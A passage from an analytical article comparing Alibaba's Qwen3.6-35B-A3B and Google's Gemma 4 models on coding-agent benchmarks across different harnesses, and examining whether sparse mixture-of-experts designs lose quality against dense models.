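|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.0 | 57.4 | 437 s | 770 s |
| Claude Code | 63.2 | 61.2 | 343 s | 1,338 s |
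| OpenCode | 54.8 | 60.6 | 370 s | 889 s |
| Average | 61.0 | 59.7 | 383 s | 999 s |

Qwen's average lead is only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Gemma scores 5 to 9 points higher in these tools than in Alibaba's harness, while Qwen scores 8 to 19 points lower. Alibaba's harness therefore seems to have suited the company's own model unusually well and Gemma unusually badly.

The leaderboard's second benchmark shows the same pattern. Qwen leads 47.9 to 46.9 in Pi and 45.8 to 41.7 in Claude Code, but trails 37.5 to 41.7 in OpenCode.

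The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen because Red Hat used a 4-bit version of Qwen and an 8-bit version of Gemma. In a separate test by Red Hat AI, 4-bit quantization lowered Qwen's score on this benchmark by 4.6 points. Adding those points back would raise Qwen's average lead to about 6 points.

In Claude Code, 7.0 percent of Gemma's runs ended in an execution error, compared with 0.2 percent of Qwen's. If the leaderboard counts those runs as failures, they could account for Gemma's whole two-point deficit in that harness.

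The leaderboard also gives Qwen3.8-27B 94.0 percent in OpenCode but 63.2 percent in Pi, an unusually large difference for one model. The exact figures for Qwen3.6 and Gemma may therefore be unreliable, but all three Gemma scores are above Alibaba's 52.0.

Qwen's lead on SWE-bench Verified is probably between one and six points in ordinary coding tools. It could be larger with a well-designed harness. Gupta and colleagues measured 72.9 percent for Qwen with their harness, nearly 12 points above Gemma's best score on Red Hat's leaderboard, but Gemma might also improve with a harness that suited it.

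Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 8.6-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 looks more credible than its lead on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba's Terminal-Bench 2.0 results give Gemma 4-31B a 1.3-point lead over Qwen3.5-27B, and Artificial Analysis independently found a 3-point lead on Terminal-Bench Hard. Alibaba's SWE-bench Verified results, which put Gemma 23 points behind Qwen3.5-27B, have no such agreement. Still, the Terminus-2 harness may have lowered Gemma's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score, as it seems to have lowered Qwen3.5-27B's.

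Qwen and Gemma differ much more clearly in speed than in scores. Gemma took 1.8 to 3.9 times as long per task as Qwen on Red Hat's leaderboard, though the 4-bit format probably gave Qwen some of this advantage. In Pi, Qwen was faster even though it processed about 1.6 million tokens per task, twice as many as Gemma.

### What the comparison can show about sparse models

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shows that a model with about 3 billion active parameters can match a good dense model with ten times as many on most exam-style tests and on fixing software bugs. This does not prove that a sparse design does not reduce quality, because Alibaba and Google used different training data and had different aims. Google removed benchmark questions from its data and stopped collecting it in January 2025, while Alibaba has disclosed neither its data nor its cutoff date. Alibaba also concentrated on coding agents,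 where Qwen's lead is largest.

Models from the same company make a better test of sparsity. Google DeepMind gives results for its sparse model and for dense models on either side of it in size:

| Test | Gemma 4-31B (dense) | Gemma 4-26B-A4B (sparse) | Gemma 4-12B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 |
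| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| RULER, 128K tokens (retrieval) | 96.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| Tau2, retail (customer service) | 86.4 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| Tau2, telecom (customer service) | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |

On most of the exam-style tests, the sparse Gemma model scores close to the 31B model and clearly beats the 12B one. On Terminal-Bench Hard and the telecom test, it scores below even the 12B model, although it has twice as many total parameters. The dense and sparse Qwen3.6 models show the same pattern, but more weakly. The 12B Gemma is an imperfect control because it processes images without a separate encoder and its training data included audio.

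A sparse model need not be weak at agent work. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has fewer active parameters than Gemma 4-26B-A4B but scores 17 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Alibaba's training is a likely reason. Independent results suggest that Alibaba already had an advantage before Qwen3.6. In April, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 44 points on its index of agent tests, compared with 32 for Gemma 4-26B-A4B.
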